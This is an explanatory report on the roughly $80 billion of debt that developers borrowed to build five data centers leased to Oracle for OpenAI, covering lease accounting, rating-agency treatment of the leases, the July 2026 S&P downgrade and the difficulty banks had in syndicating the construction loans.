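# Oracle's leased data centers and the debt of the developers that build them

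## What does Oracle lease, who builds it, and who borrows the money?

Oracle Corporation is an American software company, best known for its databases, that now also sells computing power for artificial intelligence. It provides this computing from data centers, which are large buildings full of servers, with the electricity supply and cooling that the servers need. Oracle leases the buildings at its five largest sites from companies that developers and investment firms set up for the purpose. Those companies have borrowed about $80 billion from banks and bond investors to pay for construction, and the lenders depend on Oracle's rent to get their money back.

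Oracle leases all five sites mainly to serve OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July 2025 the two companies agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, a deal OpenAI (2025) valued at more than $300 billion over five years. The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The $300 billion is the value of the computing contract over its life, not a construction bill that Oracle must pay upfront. Oracle said in November 2026 that it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfill the contract, according to Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026).

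### From OpenAI's payment to a lender's interest

OpenAI has a contract with Oracle for cloud computing. Oracle has a lease with a project company, which exists to own one site and borrow against that site's lease. Bankers also call this a special-purpose vehicle. The project company has a loan agreement with banks or has sold bonds to investors.

In Abilene, Texas, for example, the data center developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a joint company to build the campus, and that company borrowed about $10 billion, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025). Because the joint company is the borrower, its lenders can claim the site and its rent if it defaults, but they generally cannot pursue Crusoe's or Blue Owl's other assets.

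*Oracle’s Deluge of AI Debt Pushes Wall Street to the Limit* (Hindustan Times, April 2026) describes Oracle as the tenant in these deals and OpenAI as the subtenant. OpenAI's money therefore reaches the lenders only through Oracle, and Oracle must pay rent even if OpenAI does not pay its bills. Oracle (2026) warns in its annual report that if a key customer could not pay, Oracle could be "locked into multi-year commitments for excess data center space" without the matching revenue.

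In October 2025, Oracle gave investors the example of a project with $60 billion of revenue over six years and a gross margin of 35% (Fortune, 2025). At that margin, for each dollar that OpenAI pays, Oracle would spend about 65 cents on providing the service, including servers, electricity and rent. The other 35 cents would go towards Oracle's remaining expenses, including interest on its own bonds, and towards profit. The project company receives the rent and pays its lenders first, then its owners.

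A rough estimate suggests that interest on the Michigan site's debt will equal about 8 cents of each dollar OpenAI pays for computing there. The project company owes bondholders $14 billion at 7.5% interest, or $1.05 billion a year. If the $300 billion OpenAI has promised were spread evenly over five years and 4.5 gigawatts, Oracle would earn about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, and the Michigan campus has slightly more than one gigawatt. The real payments will be less even, since the sites open at different times and fill up gradually.

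### Buildings and equipment

Developers finance the land, building shell, power supply and cooling. Oracle or its customers finance the chips, servers and networking equipment. According to the technology news site The Stack, Doug Kehring, then Oracle's principal financial officer, said on a December 2025 earnings call that the vast majority of Oracle's capital spending went on equipment that earns revenue, while leases covered land, buildings and power. Oracle buys the equipment very late in construction so that it can start charging customers soon after paying for it.

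Some customers now pay for the chips themselves. By June 2026, customers had paid in advance for or agreed to supply $75 billion of hardware, according to Oracle's annual results (2026). This reduces what Oracle must borrow, but not what the developers must borrow. Land, construction, utility connections and cooling still need other funding, according to TechRepublic's *Oracle’s AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines*.

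Oracle's own borrowings, which stood at $125 billion at the end of August 2026, help pay for equipment. The project companies borrow to pay for buildings, and only their borrowings count as project debt. This division has exceptions. In Michigan, Oracle is paying for a battery installation that the local utility, DTE Energy, will use to help supply the campus, and Oracle has said it will bear all energy costs at the New Mexico site.

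### How lenders describe the debt

Project debt comes in two main forms, construction loans and project bonds. A construction loan is a bank loan that covers the building period and lasts a few years. The borrower plans to replace it with longer-term debt once the tenant is paying rent. The banks that arrange a very large construction loan usually intend to syndicate it, or sell parts of it to other lenders. A project bond is long-term debt that the project company sells to investors and repays from the rent. A company that sells project bonds before construction ends doesn't have to replace a short-term bank loan later, but it pays long-term interest rates while the building is unfinished.

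A bond's yield is the yearly return an investor earns at the price paid for it. Its spread is the difference between that yield and the yield of a government bond of similar maturity, which is the extra return investors want for taking the risk. Traders quote spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Oracle sold $10 billion of its own bonds in November 2026, and the longest of them, due in 20 years, yielded 3.35 percentage points (335 basis points) more than US Treasury bonds, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*.

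Lenders can sell the debt before it falls due, at a price quoted in cents per dollar owed. In September 2026, banks offered pieces of the New Mexico loans at 89 to 91 cents, according to CNA's *Oracle's $18 billion data center debt under pressure, FT reports*. A bank that sells $100 million of loans at 90 cents receives $90 million and loses $10 million. The buyer is still owed the full $100 million, plus interest on that amount, so a lower price means a higher yield.

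Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay their debts. A rating of BBB- or higher (Baa3 or higher at Moody's) is investment grade, and anything lower is junk. Many insurers and funds have rules that limit how much junk debt they may hold. S&P lowered Oracle's rating to BBB- in July 2026, so one more cut by S&P would lower its rating to junk.

### The five sites

Hindustan Times gives the size of the loans for four of the sites. For the fifth, in Michigan, CNA's *Related Digital secures financing for $16 billion Oracle data center in Michigan* reports $14 billion of bonds. Funds run by the asset manager PIMCO bought about $10 billion of them. Vested Finance's *Oracle’s $38 Billion AI Debt Deal Signals the Next Phase* shows how Vantage's $38 billion is split between Texas and Wisconsin. Oracle gave the delivery dates in June 2026, before the New Mexico project ran into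 difficulties.

| Site | Developer | Planned capacity | Project debt | Date of debt | First delivery to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe, with Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure | 1.2 GW | About $10 billion, construction loans | 2025 | 2025 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage Data Centers | About 2.5 GW together with Port Washington | About $23 billion, construction loans | Late 2025 | First half of 2027 |
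| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage Data Centers | Included in the figure for Shackelford County | About $15 billion, construction loans | Late 2025 | Second half of 2027 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico ("Project Jupiter") | Stack Infrastructure, owned by Blue Owl | 2.45 GW | About $18 billion, construction loans | Late 2025 | First half of 2027 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | More than 1 GW | $14 billion, project bonds | April 2026 | Second half of 2027 |

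The two Vantage sites, in Shackelford County and Wisconsin, have an estimated combined capacity of about 2.5 gigawatts. OpenAI said in September 2025 that these two sites, Doña Ana County in New Mexico and a possible 600-megawatt expansion at Abilene could together deliver more than 5.5 gigawatts. The estimate subtracts the Abilene expansion, which Crusoe later leased to Microsoft, and the 2.45 gigawatts that The Straits Times' *HSBC offloads US$300m in troubled data centre loan at steep discount* gives for New Mexico.

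Sources disagree even on the capacity of the Abilene campus. Project Finance International's *DC deals go short* puts it at 1.2 gigawatts. AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, a summary of Oracle's results for the quarter to August 2026, reports that six of the eight buildings deliver 618 megawatts, or 75% of the total, which implies a full capacity of about 820 megawatts. The smaller figure probably counts only the power available to the computers, while the larger one also includes cooling and other uses.

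The debt may not cover the full cost of a campus. The Michigan bonds come to nearly $14 billion per gigawatt, while the New Mexico loans come to only about $7 billion per gigawatt. Press reports described the New Mexico loans as a way to start construction, so finishing all 2.45 gigawatts would probably take more financing.

### Why the published totals differ

The debts of the five sites add up to about $80 billion. The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund* gives a total of $72 billion by adding $38 billion for Vantage, $18 billion for New Mexico and $16.3 billion for Michigan. It omits Abilene, and its Michigan figure includes about $2 billion of equity, which is the owners' own money and doesn't have to be repaid. Vested Finance also omits Abilene but uses $14 billion for Michigan, for a total of $70 billion.

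A larger total, $96 billion, dates from November 2025. The Financial Times compiled it and Fortune (2025) set out its parts, which cover OpenAI's partners in general:

- $30 billion that SoftBank, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave had already borrowed
- $28 billion of loans to Blue Owl and Crusoe, which matches the Abilene and New Mexico loans combined
- $38 billion for the Vantage sites, then still under negotiation

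The Michigan bonds did not yet exist. Subtracting the first $30 billion, which is not project debt for these sites, and adding $14 billion for Michigan gives $80 billion again.

Some of the remaining difference is rounding. JPMorgan Chase lent $2.3 billion for the first phase at Abilene (Commercial Observer, *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project*, 2025) and $7 billion for the second (Commercial Observer, *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development*). The loans total $9.3 billion, which newspapers generally report as "about $10 billion".

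Oracle's lease commitments are separate from the project debt and much larger. EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026) reports that at the end of August 2026 Oracle had $288 billion of commitments under leases that had not yet begun. That figure covers many years of rent and includes Oracle's other data centers. Adding it to the project debt would count some of the same money twice, because the project companies will use the rent to repay their lenders.

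### Why the parties wanted this arrangement

Oracle needed a lot of capacity quickly and did not have the cash to build it. Its operations generated $32 billion in cash in the fiscal year to May 2026, but its capital spending exceeded that by $23.7 billion. If Oracle had also borrowed the $80 billion for the buildings, its debt would have been nearly two-thirds higher. Leasing kept the construction debt off its balance sheet and left it more room to borrow for chips.

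The leases also appealed to Oracle because of when payments begin. Kehring told analysts that Oracle pays nothing until the developer delivers a finished data center with its utilities. That is how the leases normally work, but it may not always hold. In 2026, Oracle sent the developer in New Mexico a force majeure notice, a claim that events outside Oracle's control excuse or delay a duty. According to The Straits Times, the purpose was to put off payments if the project went off course. Oracle would have had little need for the notice if it could never owe rent on an unfinished building.

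Oracle's agreement with OpenAI covers five years, but the leases it had signed and not yet begun in November 2025 were generally for 15 to 19 years, according to a company filing that TechRadar quoted. Oracle acknowledges in its annual report that its leases and customer contracts typically do not match in length or price, and that it might not find another use for the space on acceptable terms if a customer did not renew. Oracle is in effect betting that customers will pay enough to cover the rent for a decade or more after the present OpenAI agreement ends.

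A long lease to a large company lets a developer build with mostly borrowed money. Related Digital (2026) put the cost of the Michigan campus at $16 billion. Since the bonds supplied $14 billion, Related Digital and funds affiliated with the investment firm Blackstone needed only about $2 billion of equity to own it. They keep whatever rent remains after the debt payments, and the project company still has the building when the lease ends. But they are the first to lose money if the rent does not cover the debt.

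Lenders saw a large new market in AI infrastructure. Morgan Stanley estimated that spending on it would total $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, and that about half of the money would have to come from outside the technology companies. Oracle's leases offered many years of rent from an investment-grade tenant. Banks also earn upfront fees on construction loans, and the Michigan bonds paid a higher yield than Oracle's own. About 20 banks joined the New Mexico loan, and Vantage said that more than 50 lenders took part in its two loans. But banks and investment firms usually cap how much they will lend against any one tenant, and Oracle was the tenant at every site.

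## Why is the debt missing from Oracle's balance sheet, and do rating agencies count it anyway?

The project debt does not appear on Oracle's balance sheet because Oracle neither owns nor controls the project companies that owe it. US accounting rules also keep most of Oracle's future rent off its balance sheet until the landlord hands over the building. Rating agencies generally treat a lease as debt once it begins, and S&P's forecasts also include leases that have not yet begun. Estimates of how indebted Oracle is differ widely, mainly because analysts disagree about when to count the rent and what earnings to compare it with.

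### When a lease enters the accounts

US companies account for leases under ASC 842, a standard from the Financial Accounting Standards Board. A tenant records a lease on its balance sheet at commencement, the day the landlord makes the property available. Until then, a signed lease stays off the balance sheet, even if the tenant cannot cancel it.

When the lease commences, the tenant discounts the fixed rent for the whole lease. Discounting reduces later payments more, because a dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. The tenant records the sum of the discounted payments as its lease liability, along with an asset of similar size for its right to use the building.

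A tenant that cannot work out the interest rate built into a lease discounts the future rent at the rate it would pay on a secured loan of similar length. Oracle generally does this, and its average rate was 5.7% in May 2026. A company with weaker credit can report a smaller liability for the same rent, because its higher borrowing rate lowers the present value of the payments.

Rent can start before or after the commencement date. If a landlord lets Oracle into a building to install servers several months before rent is due, Oracle records the liability when it gets access. If Oracle had to pay rent on an unfinished building, it would record those payments as prepaid rent and keep the rest of the rent off its balance sheet until the handover. Developers usually hand over large campuses one building at a time, so the liability enters Oracle's accounts in stages. Six of the eight buildings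 at Abilene were delivering power by August 2026, so much of the rent for that campus is probably on Oracle's balance sheet already.

ASC 842 divides leases into finance leases and operating leases. A finance lease resembles a purchase on credit, for example because the tenant becomes the owner at the end or because the lease covers most of the building's useful life. All other leases are operating leases. Both kinds create a liability, but neither adds to the balance sheet line for bonds and bank loans. Oracle shows its long-term operating leases on a separate line and includes finance leases in "other" liabilities. The data center leases will therefore not add to the $125 billion of borrowings Oracle had in August 2026 when they begin.

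### Why Oracle does not record the buildings or the loans sooner

ASC 842 has a special rule for a building that a landlord constructs for a particular tenant, which accountants call a build-to-suit project. A tenant that controls the building during construction must record the construction costs as its own asset, along with a liability for the money the landlord has spent. The standard lists several situations that amount to control:

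- The tenant can take over the unfinished building at any time, for example by paying the landlord for it.
- The landlord can demand payment for the work done so far and has no alternative use for the building.
- The tenant owns both the land and the building, or controls the land without having leased it to the landlord for nearly all of the building's useful life.

The known facts about Oracle's sites do not fit these descriptions. The developers and their partners own the project companies, which own the sites. Oracle's annual report mentions options to extend or end some leases but no right to buy an unfinished building. Other companies also seem able to use the buildings, since Crusoe leased the planned expansion at Abilene to Microsoft.

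The result might have been different under the standard that ASC 842 replaced in 2019. Accountants then looked at who bore the risks of construction, and a tenant that guaranteed most of a building's cost could count as its owner. The current rule depends on who controls the building, so a tenant can accept much of the construction risk, perhaps even a duty to pay rent on an unfinished building, without recording the building as its own.

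A separate standard, ASC 810, determines when one company must consolidate another, which means including all of the other's assets and debts in its own accounts. A company that holds a majority of another's votes must usually consolidate it. Votes are a poor guide when a company has little equity and few decisions left to make, so ASC 810 has another test for "variable interest entities". The standard presumes that a company is one if its equity is less than 10% of its assets, unless there is evidence that the equity is enough. In Michigan, the owners' $2 billion of equity is 12.5% of the $16 billion cost, but equity above 10% can still be too little.

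Under ASC 810, a company must consolidate a variable interest entity if it both has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's financial results and is exposed to losses or gains that could be significant to the entity. For the owner of a leased data center, the activities that matter most are probably construction, borrowing, and finding a new tenant or buyer later. The developers and their investors generally make these decisions, and they lose their equity before the lenders lose anything. Oracle's rent supports the loans, but paying ordinary rent does not by itself count as exposure to the landlord's losses under ASC 810.

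Guaranteeing the landlord's loan does create that exposure, and Oracle has done so at least once. In its annual report, Oracle discloses that it guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of one landlord's borrowing, due in September 2026, on a lease that had not begun. It does not name the site. Oracle would have had to consolidate the landlord only if it also had power over the landlord's main decisions. But if the landlord had defaulted, Oracle would have owed money on the loan, which is a more direct risk than an obligation to pay rent.

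Oracle's annual report does not explain how the company applied these tests to each landlord. Its auditor's report provides some indirect evidence, because US auditors must identify the most difficult judgments in an audit. *Oracle, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, compares Oracle with the cloud company CoreWeave. Deloitte listed the consolidation of a financing vehicle among the hardest judgments at CoreWeave, while Ernst & Young listed only uncertain tax positions at Oracle. This suggests that Ernst & Young did not consider Oracle's separation from its landlords an especially difficult judgment, though the evidence is weak because the two companies finance themselves differently.

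When a lease commences, Oracle records a liability for the rent, and the developer's project company still owes its lenders. Oracle's liability depends on the rent, so it would stay the same even if the project company later repaid half its loan.

### The growth of Oracle's commitments

In the notes to its accounts, Oracle discloses the total rent on leases that have not begun. The total was just under $100 billion in its quarterly report to August (*Form 10-Q*, 2025), $248 billion in its quarterly report to November (*Form 10-Q*, 2025), and $260 billion in its annual report for the year to May 2026.

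| End of period | Rent on leases not yet begun | Length of those leases | Operating lease liability | Finance lease liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $99.8 billion | 10 to 16 years | $16.3 billion | $4.0 billion |
| November 2025 | $248 billion | 15 to 19 years | $18.7 billion | $5.0 billion |
| May 2026 | $260 billion | 15 to 19 years | $30.2 billion | $7.7 billion |

The $148 billion increase between August and November 2025 surprised credit analysts. Two at the research firm CreditSights called the disclosure a "bombshell", according to Wealth Professional's *Oracle’s race to power OpenAI puts its own credit on the line*. At the end of November, Oracle's rent on leases that had not begun came to $248 billion, more than ten times its lease liabilities of $23.7 billion. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the liabilities are discounted and the $248 billion is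 not.

More leases then began to appear on the balance sheet. The long-term part of the operating lease liability rose from $16.3 billion in November to $18.5 billion in February 2026, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Operating Lease, Liability, Noncurrent of ORACLE CORP*, and to $26.6 billion in May. Oracle probably signed a little over $30 billion of new leases between November and May, although its total for leases not yet begun increased by only $12 billion. Recorded lease liabilities grew by $14 billion over the same six months, which probably represents about $20 billion of rent before discounting. New leases must have replaced that $20 billion in the total and added the other $12 billion.

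By the end of August 2026 the total had reached $288 billion, as EconoTimes reported. Nearly all of it was for data centers.

OpenAI will not use all of this space. Oracle (2025) reported new contracts with Meta, Nvidia and others in the quarter when the lease total jumped. In June 2026 Oracle had a backlog of $638 billion, the amount customers have agreed to pay for services it has not yet provided. More than half came from OpenAI, according to The Daily Upside's *Will Wall Street Stomach Oracle’s Costly AI Transformation?*. In *AI Patient Zero*, the newsletter writer Rod Dubitsky (2026) put OpenAI's share of the August backlog at about 45%. Both shares are outside estimates. When capefearadvisors searched Oracle's filings for a breakdown of the backlog by named customer, it found none. Oracle's lease disclosures do not break down the rent by customer either.

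### What the rent is worth today

The $248 billion total adds up payments that Oracle will make over many years. To compare it with a debt, one has to discount it. Suppose that Oracle pays the money evenly over 17 years, the middle of the range it gave, and that the discount rate is 6.5%. The rent is then about $14.6 billion a year. The payment due after one year is worth $13.7 billion today, and the one due after 17 years is worth only $5 billion. The value of all 17 payments is

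$14.6 billion × (1 − 1.065⁻¹⁷) ÷ 0.065 ≈ $147 billion.

The estimate depends on the discount rate and the timing of the payments. At 5.7%, the average rate Oracle applied to its existing leases in May 2026, the same payments are worth about $156 billion. If every lease started two years later, the value at 6.5% would be about $130 billion. Rents that rise over time would also lower the value, because Oracle would pay more of the total in later years.

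Oracle paid $3 billion in cash on its leases in the fiscal year to May 2026. Another $14.6 billion a year in rent would make the total nearly six times as large. The added rent would equal almost half of the $32 billion that Oracle's operations generated that year, although the new data centers should also bring in revenue.

The developers' debt is about $80 billion, and neither the $248 billion nor the $147 billion figure is an estimate of it. Oracle's commitments also cover other data centers, and they include interest and a profit for the owners. They can also include charges for services that come with the building.

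Interest alone can make Oracle's reported lease commitments much larger than the debt behind them. A project company that borrows $10 billion at 7.5% and repays it in equal yearly amounts over 17 years will pay about $18 billion in total. If rent exactly covered those payments, Oracle would report $18 billion of commitments before the lease began. When the lease began, Oracle would record a liability of $10.7 billion, using a discount rate of 6.5%. The liability would exceed the loan because Oracle's discount rate is lower than the project company's borrowing rate.

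### How the agencies add leases to debt

Rating agencies and investors often measure a company's indebtedness by its leverage, which is debt divided by yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). A leverage of 4 means the debt equals four years of these earnings. Analysts define debt and earnings differently, so one company can have several leverage figures on the same day.

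Patturaja Murugaboopathy of Reuters calculated in *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* that Oracle's borrowings were about 4.4 times its EBITDA in May 2026, or about 5.7 times including the leases already on its balance sheet. S&P's figure for the same month was 3.6, according to Vidya Ranganathan, also of Reuters.

| Source | Period | Leverage | Debt included |
|---|---|---|---|
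| CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits* | November 2025 | 2.8 | Debt minus cash |
| S&P, reported by Ranganathan | May 2026 | 3.6 | S&P's adjusted debt |
| Murugaboopathy | May 2026 | 4.4 | Borrowings only |
| Murugaboopathy | May 2026 | 5.7 | Borrowings and leases that had begun |
| S&P forecast, reported by Murugaboopathy | Fiscal 2027 | About 4.4 | S&P's adjusted debt, with future leases |
| Moody's forecast, reported by Ranganathan | Near term | Approaching 5 | Moody's adjusted debt |
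| Dubitsky | November 2026 | 9.3 | His own broader measure |

S&P's ratio of 3.6 is lower than Murugaboopathy's ratios even though S&P counts leases, probably because S&P usually subtracts cash from debt and adds some costs back to earnings, including operating lease rent and stock-based pay. A rough calculation supports this. In May 2026 Oracle had $129.5 billion of borrowings, $37.9 billion of lease liabilities and about $31 billion of cash, so its adjusted debt was about $136 billion. Murugaboopathy's ratios imply EBITDA of about $29 billion, and adding back $2.8 billion of rent and perhaps $4.6 billion of stock-based pay raises that to about $37 billion. Adjusted debt is therefore about 3.7 times adjusted EBITDA.

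Murugaboopathy reported that S&P has also included the $260 billion of leases that had not begun in May in its forecast of Oracle's adjusted debt. S&P probably adds each lease when it expects the lease to begin, which would match the new rent with new income from the data center. If S&P had added all the leases at once, discounted to about $155 billion, adjusted debt would have reached $291 billion, and Oracle would need about $66 billion of EBITDA for a leverage of 4.4. That much EBITDA is implausible for fiscal 2027, for which Oracle (2026) forecast total revenue of at least $90 billion.

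S&P analyst Andrew Chang said the agency could lower Oracle's rating again if leverage stayed above 4.5. S&P expected leverage to peak at 4.4 in fiscal 2027 and 2028. If debt stayed the same, earnings about 2% below the forecast would raise it to 4.5. One bad year might not lead to a downgrade, however, because leverage would have to stay above the threshold.

Fitch said in February 2026 that it would take negative action on Oracle's BBB rating if leverage stayed above 3.5x, or above 4x with rents included. Moody's reaffirmed its equivalent rating, Baa2, after the November lease disclosure, according to Wealth Professional, but kept a negative outlook, meaning a downgrade is possible. Moody's later predicted that leverage "could approach 5x temporarily". The agencies adjust their figures differently, so that ratio is not directly comparable with S&P's forecast or with S&P's and Fitch's limits.

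Oracle's banks use a different measure in their $10 billion credit line. Oracle must keep EBITDA, as the contract defines it, to at least three times its net interest expense. Leases that have not begun create no interest expense, so they do not directly affect this test.

### S&P's downgrade in July 2026

S&P lowered Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB- on July 9, 2026, according to Xpert.Digital. Chang linked the expected rise in leverage to negative cash flow and high spending. Ranganathan reported that Oracle expected capital spending of up to $95 billion in fiscal 2027, with customers covering up to $25 billion of it. S&P was also concerned about Oracle's dependence on a single customer. According to Dubitsky, it estimated that OpenAI could provide more than a third of Oracle's revenue by fiscal 2028 and a larger share by fiscal 2030.

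In the weeks after the cut, Moody's and Fitch still rated Oracle one level higher than S&P did. Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, said there was a risk that another agency would follow S&P, possibly by the end of the year.

Oracle had been trying to avoid a downgrade by raising equity as well as debt. In February 2026 it planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year from a mix of the two to keep an investment-grade balance sheet, according to Fortune (2026). By the end of August it had sold $20 billion of new shares. Oracle said in June that it did not expect to issue more debt in 2026, but it sold $10 billion of bonds in November.

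The downgrade has only a small direct effect on Oracle's existing debt and matters more when the company borrows again. Most of Oracle's bonds pay a fixed rate. The interest on its $5.1 billion bank loan depends on its ratings, but the highest margin the contract allows is only half a percentage point above the lowest, a difference of about $26 million a year.

### Is "hidden debt" a fair description?

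Dubitsky argues that the agencies are far too generous. He puts Oracle's debt at 9.3 times its earnings and says its rating should be six notches lower, which on S&P's scale would be B-, well into junk. At the earnings that Murugaboopathy's ratios imply, that would be about $274 billion of debt, but Oracle's borrowings and recorded leases came to $167 billion in May 2026. Dubitsky's ratio must therefore include a large amount of rent or equipment purchases that Oracle has agreed to but not yet recorded.

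Counting those commitments is reasonable, since Oracle generally cannot cancel a lease just because a customer stops paying. Dubitsky also notes that customers may be able to get out of their contracts in ways that Oracle cannot get out of its leases. Adding the discounted value of all the leases that had not begun in May would give leverage of about 11, higher than his figure. But that ratio compares rent on unfinished data centers with earnings from the ones already open, so it would be a good guide to Oracle's position only if the new sites earned almost nothing.

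The main disagreement is therefore about whether customers, especially OpenAI, will pay. S&P's forecast assumes that revenue arrives as the data centers open. Dubitsky estimates that if customers paid only 75% of what they had promised, Oracle's AI expansion would be about $172 billion short. Oracle's annual report says it can change the timing of some capital spending, so it could reduce the shortfall by buying fewer chips, but it would have much less freedom to reduce its rent.

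Dubitsky also objects that S&P keeps Oracle at investment grade partly because the company has committed itself to that rating. Oracle has backed this commitment to some extent by selling $20 billion of shares, which diluted its existing shareholders. But its ability to do so again depends on its share price, which would probably fall if investors began to doubt OpenAI's contract. Insurance against an Oracle default was already priced at a level typical of junk-rated companies in November 2026.

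Oracle discloses the total of its lease commitments, the range of their terms and when it expects them to begin, and Murugaboopathy points out that rating agencies may already account for them. Other technology companies follow the same accounting rules. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle together had committed to $1.09 trillion of rent on leases that had not begun, nearly four times their recorded lease liabilities. Oracle's ratio was almost seven, so its balance sheet leaves out a larger share of its lease commitments than those of most of the others.

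Some analysts report these commitments separately instead of adding them to debt. KBRA, the agency that rated the Michigan bonds, counted about $3.2 trillion of commitments and possible support payments at seven AI companies, up from $575 billion at the end of 2024. It presented this total alongside conventional leverage ratios. This avoids treating future rent as money already borrowed, but readers still have to judge how much of the total the companies can afford.

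"Debt" is also an imprecise word for the commitments. Oracle has not borrowed this money, and its rent will pay for the use of a building. Apart from any guarantees, the developers' lenders have no claim on Oracle for the amount they lent. Once a building is ready, however, the rent is a fixed obligation, much like the interest on Oracle's bonds.

Oracle's disclosures leave out details that would help investors judge the risk. The 2026 annual report gives a year-by-year schedule of payments for leases that have begun, but only one total for those that have not. It does not list the landlords, the rent for each site or what Oracle would owe if a building were late.

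## Why did banks struggle to sell the construction loans?

In 2025 banks agreed to lend about $65 billion to build Oracle's sites in Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico, and they planned to sell much of that debt to other lenders. The sales went slowly because many likely buyers were close to their limits on lending that depended on Oracle. Some buyers that still had room wanted a higher return than the loans paid.

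### How banks underwrite and syndicate a loan

A developer needs to know that it can pay for the whole building before it starts work. One or more banks therefore underwrite the loan, promising for a fee to lend the full amount even if no other lender joins. They then syndicate the loan by selling parts of it to other lenders, and each bank keeps only the part it wants to hold until the borrower repays.

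Suppose a bank underwrites a $5 billion loan for a fee of 1%, or $50 million, and wants to keep $500 million of it. If other lenders buy the remaining $4.5 billion at full price, the bank keeps its fee and earns interest on its $500 million. If they will pay only 98 cents on the dollar, the bank loses $90 million on the sale, which is more than its fee. If it refuses to sell at that price, it holds ten times as much of the loan as it intended.

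Unsold loans also make it harder for a bank to underwrite the next project. They tie up capital that regulators require the bank to hold against possible losses, and they count towards the bank's own limit on exposure to the borrower or tenant.

Most data center loans are small enough for one bank to keep. S&P Global (2026) put the median loan in 2025 at $40 million and the average at $1.2 billion. A few very large loans raised the average, including the New Mexico loan, which was 450 times the median.

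### The loans of 2025

JPMorgan Chase led both of the Abilene loans. Commercial Observer described the second, which paid for six more buildings, as a "balance sheet deal", a term for a loan that lenders keep on their books instead of packaging into securities. JPMorgan therefore probably had a lot of money in loans that depended on Oracle's rent before it began to sell the much larger Vantage loans.

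In August 2025, JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG committed to underwrite about $22 billion for Vantage's Texas campus. The investment firms Silver Lake and DigitalBridge were expected to add $3 billion of equity, according to National Technology News' *JPMorgan and MUFG back $22bn financing for Vantage Data Centers*. By early September, the two banks were leading a package of about $38 billion that also covered the Wisconsin campus, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025).

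JPMorgan and MUFG spread the risk in stages. Wells Fargo, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation (SMBC) and Société Générale first took portions of the package, according to Amodeo in *Record US$38b debt sale nears for Oracle-tied data centres*. Other banks and institutional investors took portions in a second round, which ended in October. The banks then prepared a wider sale.

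The New Mexico loan followed within weeks. SMBC, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and MUFG brought together about 20 banks to lend $18 billion and planned to sell the debt on, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). All four had also taken part in the Vantage loans.

| Site | Loan | When banks agreed or prepared it | Lead banks |
|---|---|---|---|
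| Abilene, first phase | $2.3 billion | January 2025 | JPMorgan |
| Abilene, second phase | $7.1 billion | May 2025 | JPMorgan |
| Shackelford County | $23.25 billion | August to October 2025 | JPMorgan, MUFG |
| Port Washington | $14.75 billion | September to October 2025 | JPMorgan, MUFG |
| Doña Ana County | About $18 billion | November 2025 | SMBC, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs, MUFG |

The Vantage loans were to last four years, with two options to extend by a year, and carry interest about 2.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate. Construction Owners, a trade publication, reported the same terms for the New Mexico loan while the banks were still discussing them. The benchmark for that loan was the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which tracks the cost of borrowing overnight against US government bonds. SOFR was about 4% in November 2025, so the borrowers would have paid about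 6.5%. Vantage's project companies would pay only interest during construction and start to repay the loans after the sites opened.

### Why several sites count as one exposure

A concentration limit is a lender's cap on its total exposure to one borrower or tenant. Lenders set these caps to limit their losses if one company fails.

The project companies are legally separate and are not responsible for one another's loans, but they all rely on Oracle for their rent. If Oracle stopped paying, they would all run short of money at once. Spreading loans across the five sites would reduce a lender's risk from a construction delay at one of them, but not its risk from a default by Oracle. Lenders that cap their exposure to Oracle as a tenant therefore add up their loans to all the sites, usually along with anything they have lent to Oracle itself.

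For example, a lender might cap its Oracle-related credit at $500 million and already hold $350 million, made up of $200 million in loans for Abilene, $100 million of Oracle's bonds and $50 million of Oracle's bank loan. It could then take on only $150 million more, even if the new site had a better builder or a more reliable power supply.

If every potential buyer had $150 million of room left, the banks would need more than 250 buyers for the $38 billion of Vantage loans and another 120 for New Mexico. The Vantage loans actually attracted more than 50 lenders. Fifty lenders sharing $38 billion would hold an average of $760 million each, well above the whole cap in the example. If the same 50 had also shared the Abilene and New Mexico loans, the average would have been about $1.3 billion. The lead banks can hold much more than that, so many of the smaller lenders must have taken much less.

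The number of banks that finance large construction projects is also limited. A banker who had worked on Oracle's deals said they had already approached practically all of them, according to Wallstreetcn's *Scared of being borrowed!* (2026). Matthew Moniot of the investment firm Man Group said that with loans of this size, "Banks very quickly start choking", according to Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt* (2026).

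Some lenders worried about their exposure to data centers in general, as well as to Oracle. Project financiers told Project Finance International in March 2026 that data centers might come to make up their entire loan books. A bank with that concern might turn down another data center loan even if it had never lent to the tenant.

### Some buyers wanted a higher return

Besides limits on Oracle, the prospect of higher-paying loans made the existing ones harder to sell. In January 2026, the investment bank TD Cowen compared the loans then on sale, which paid 2.5 percentage points over SOFR, with newer Oracle-related projects that banks had not yet offered to investors. The newer projects faced borrowing costs of 3 to 4.5 points over SOFR, according to Wallstreetcn. An investor with room for only one of these loans therefore had a good reason to wait for one that could pay more.

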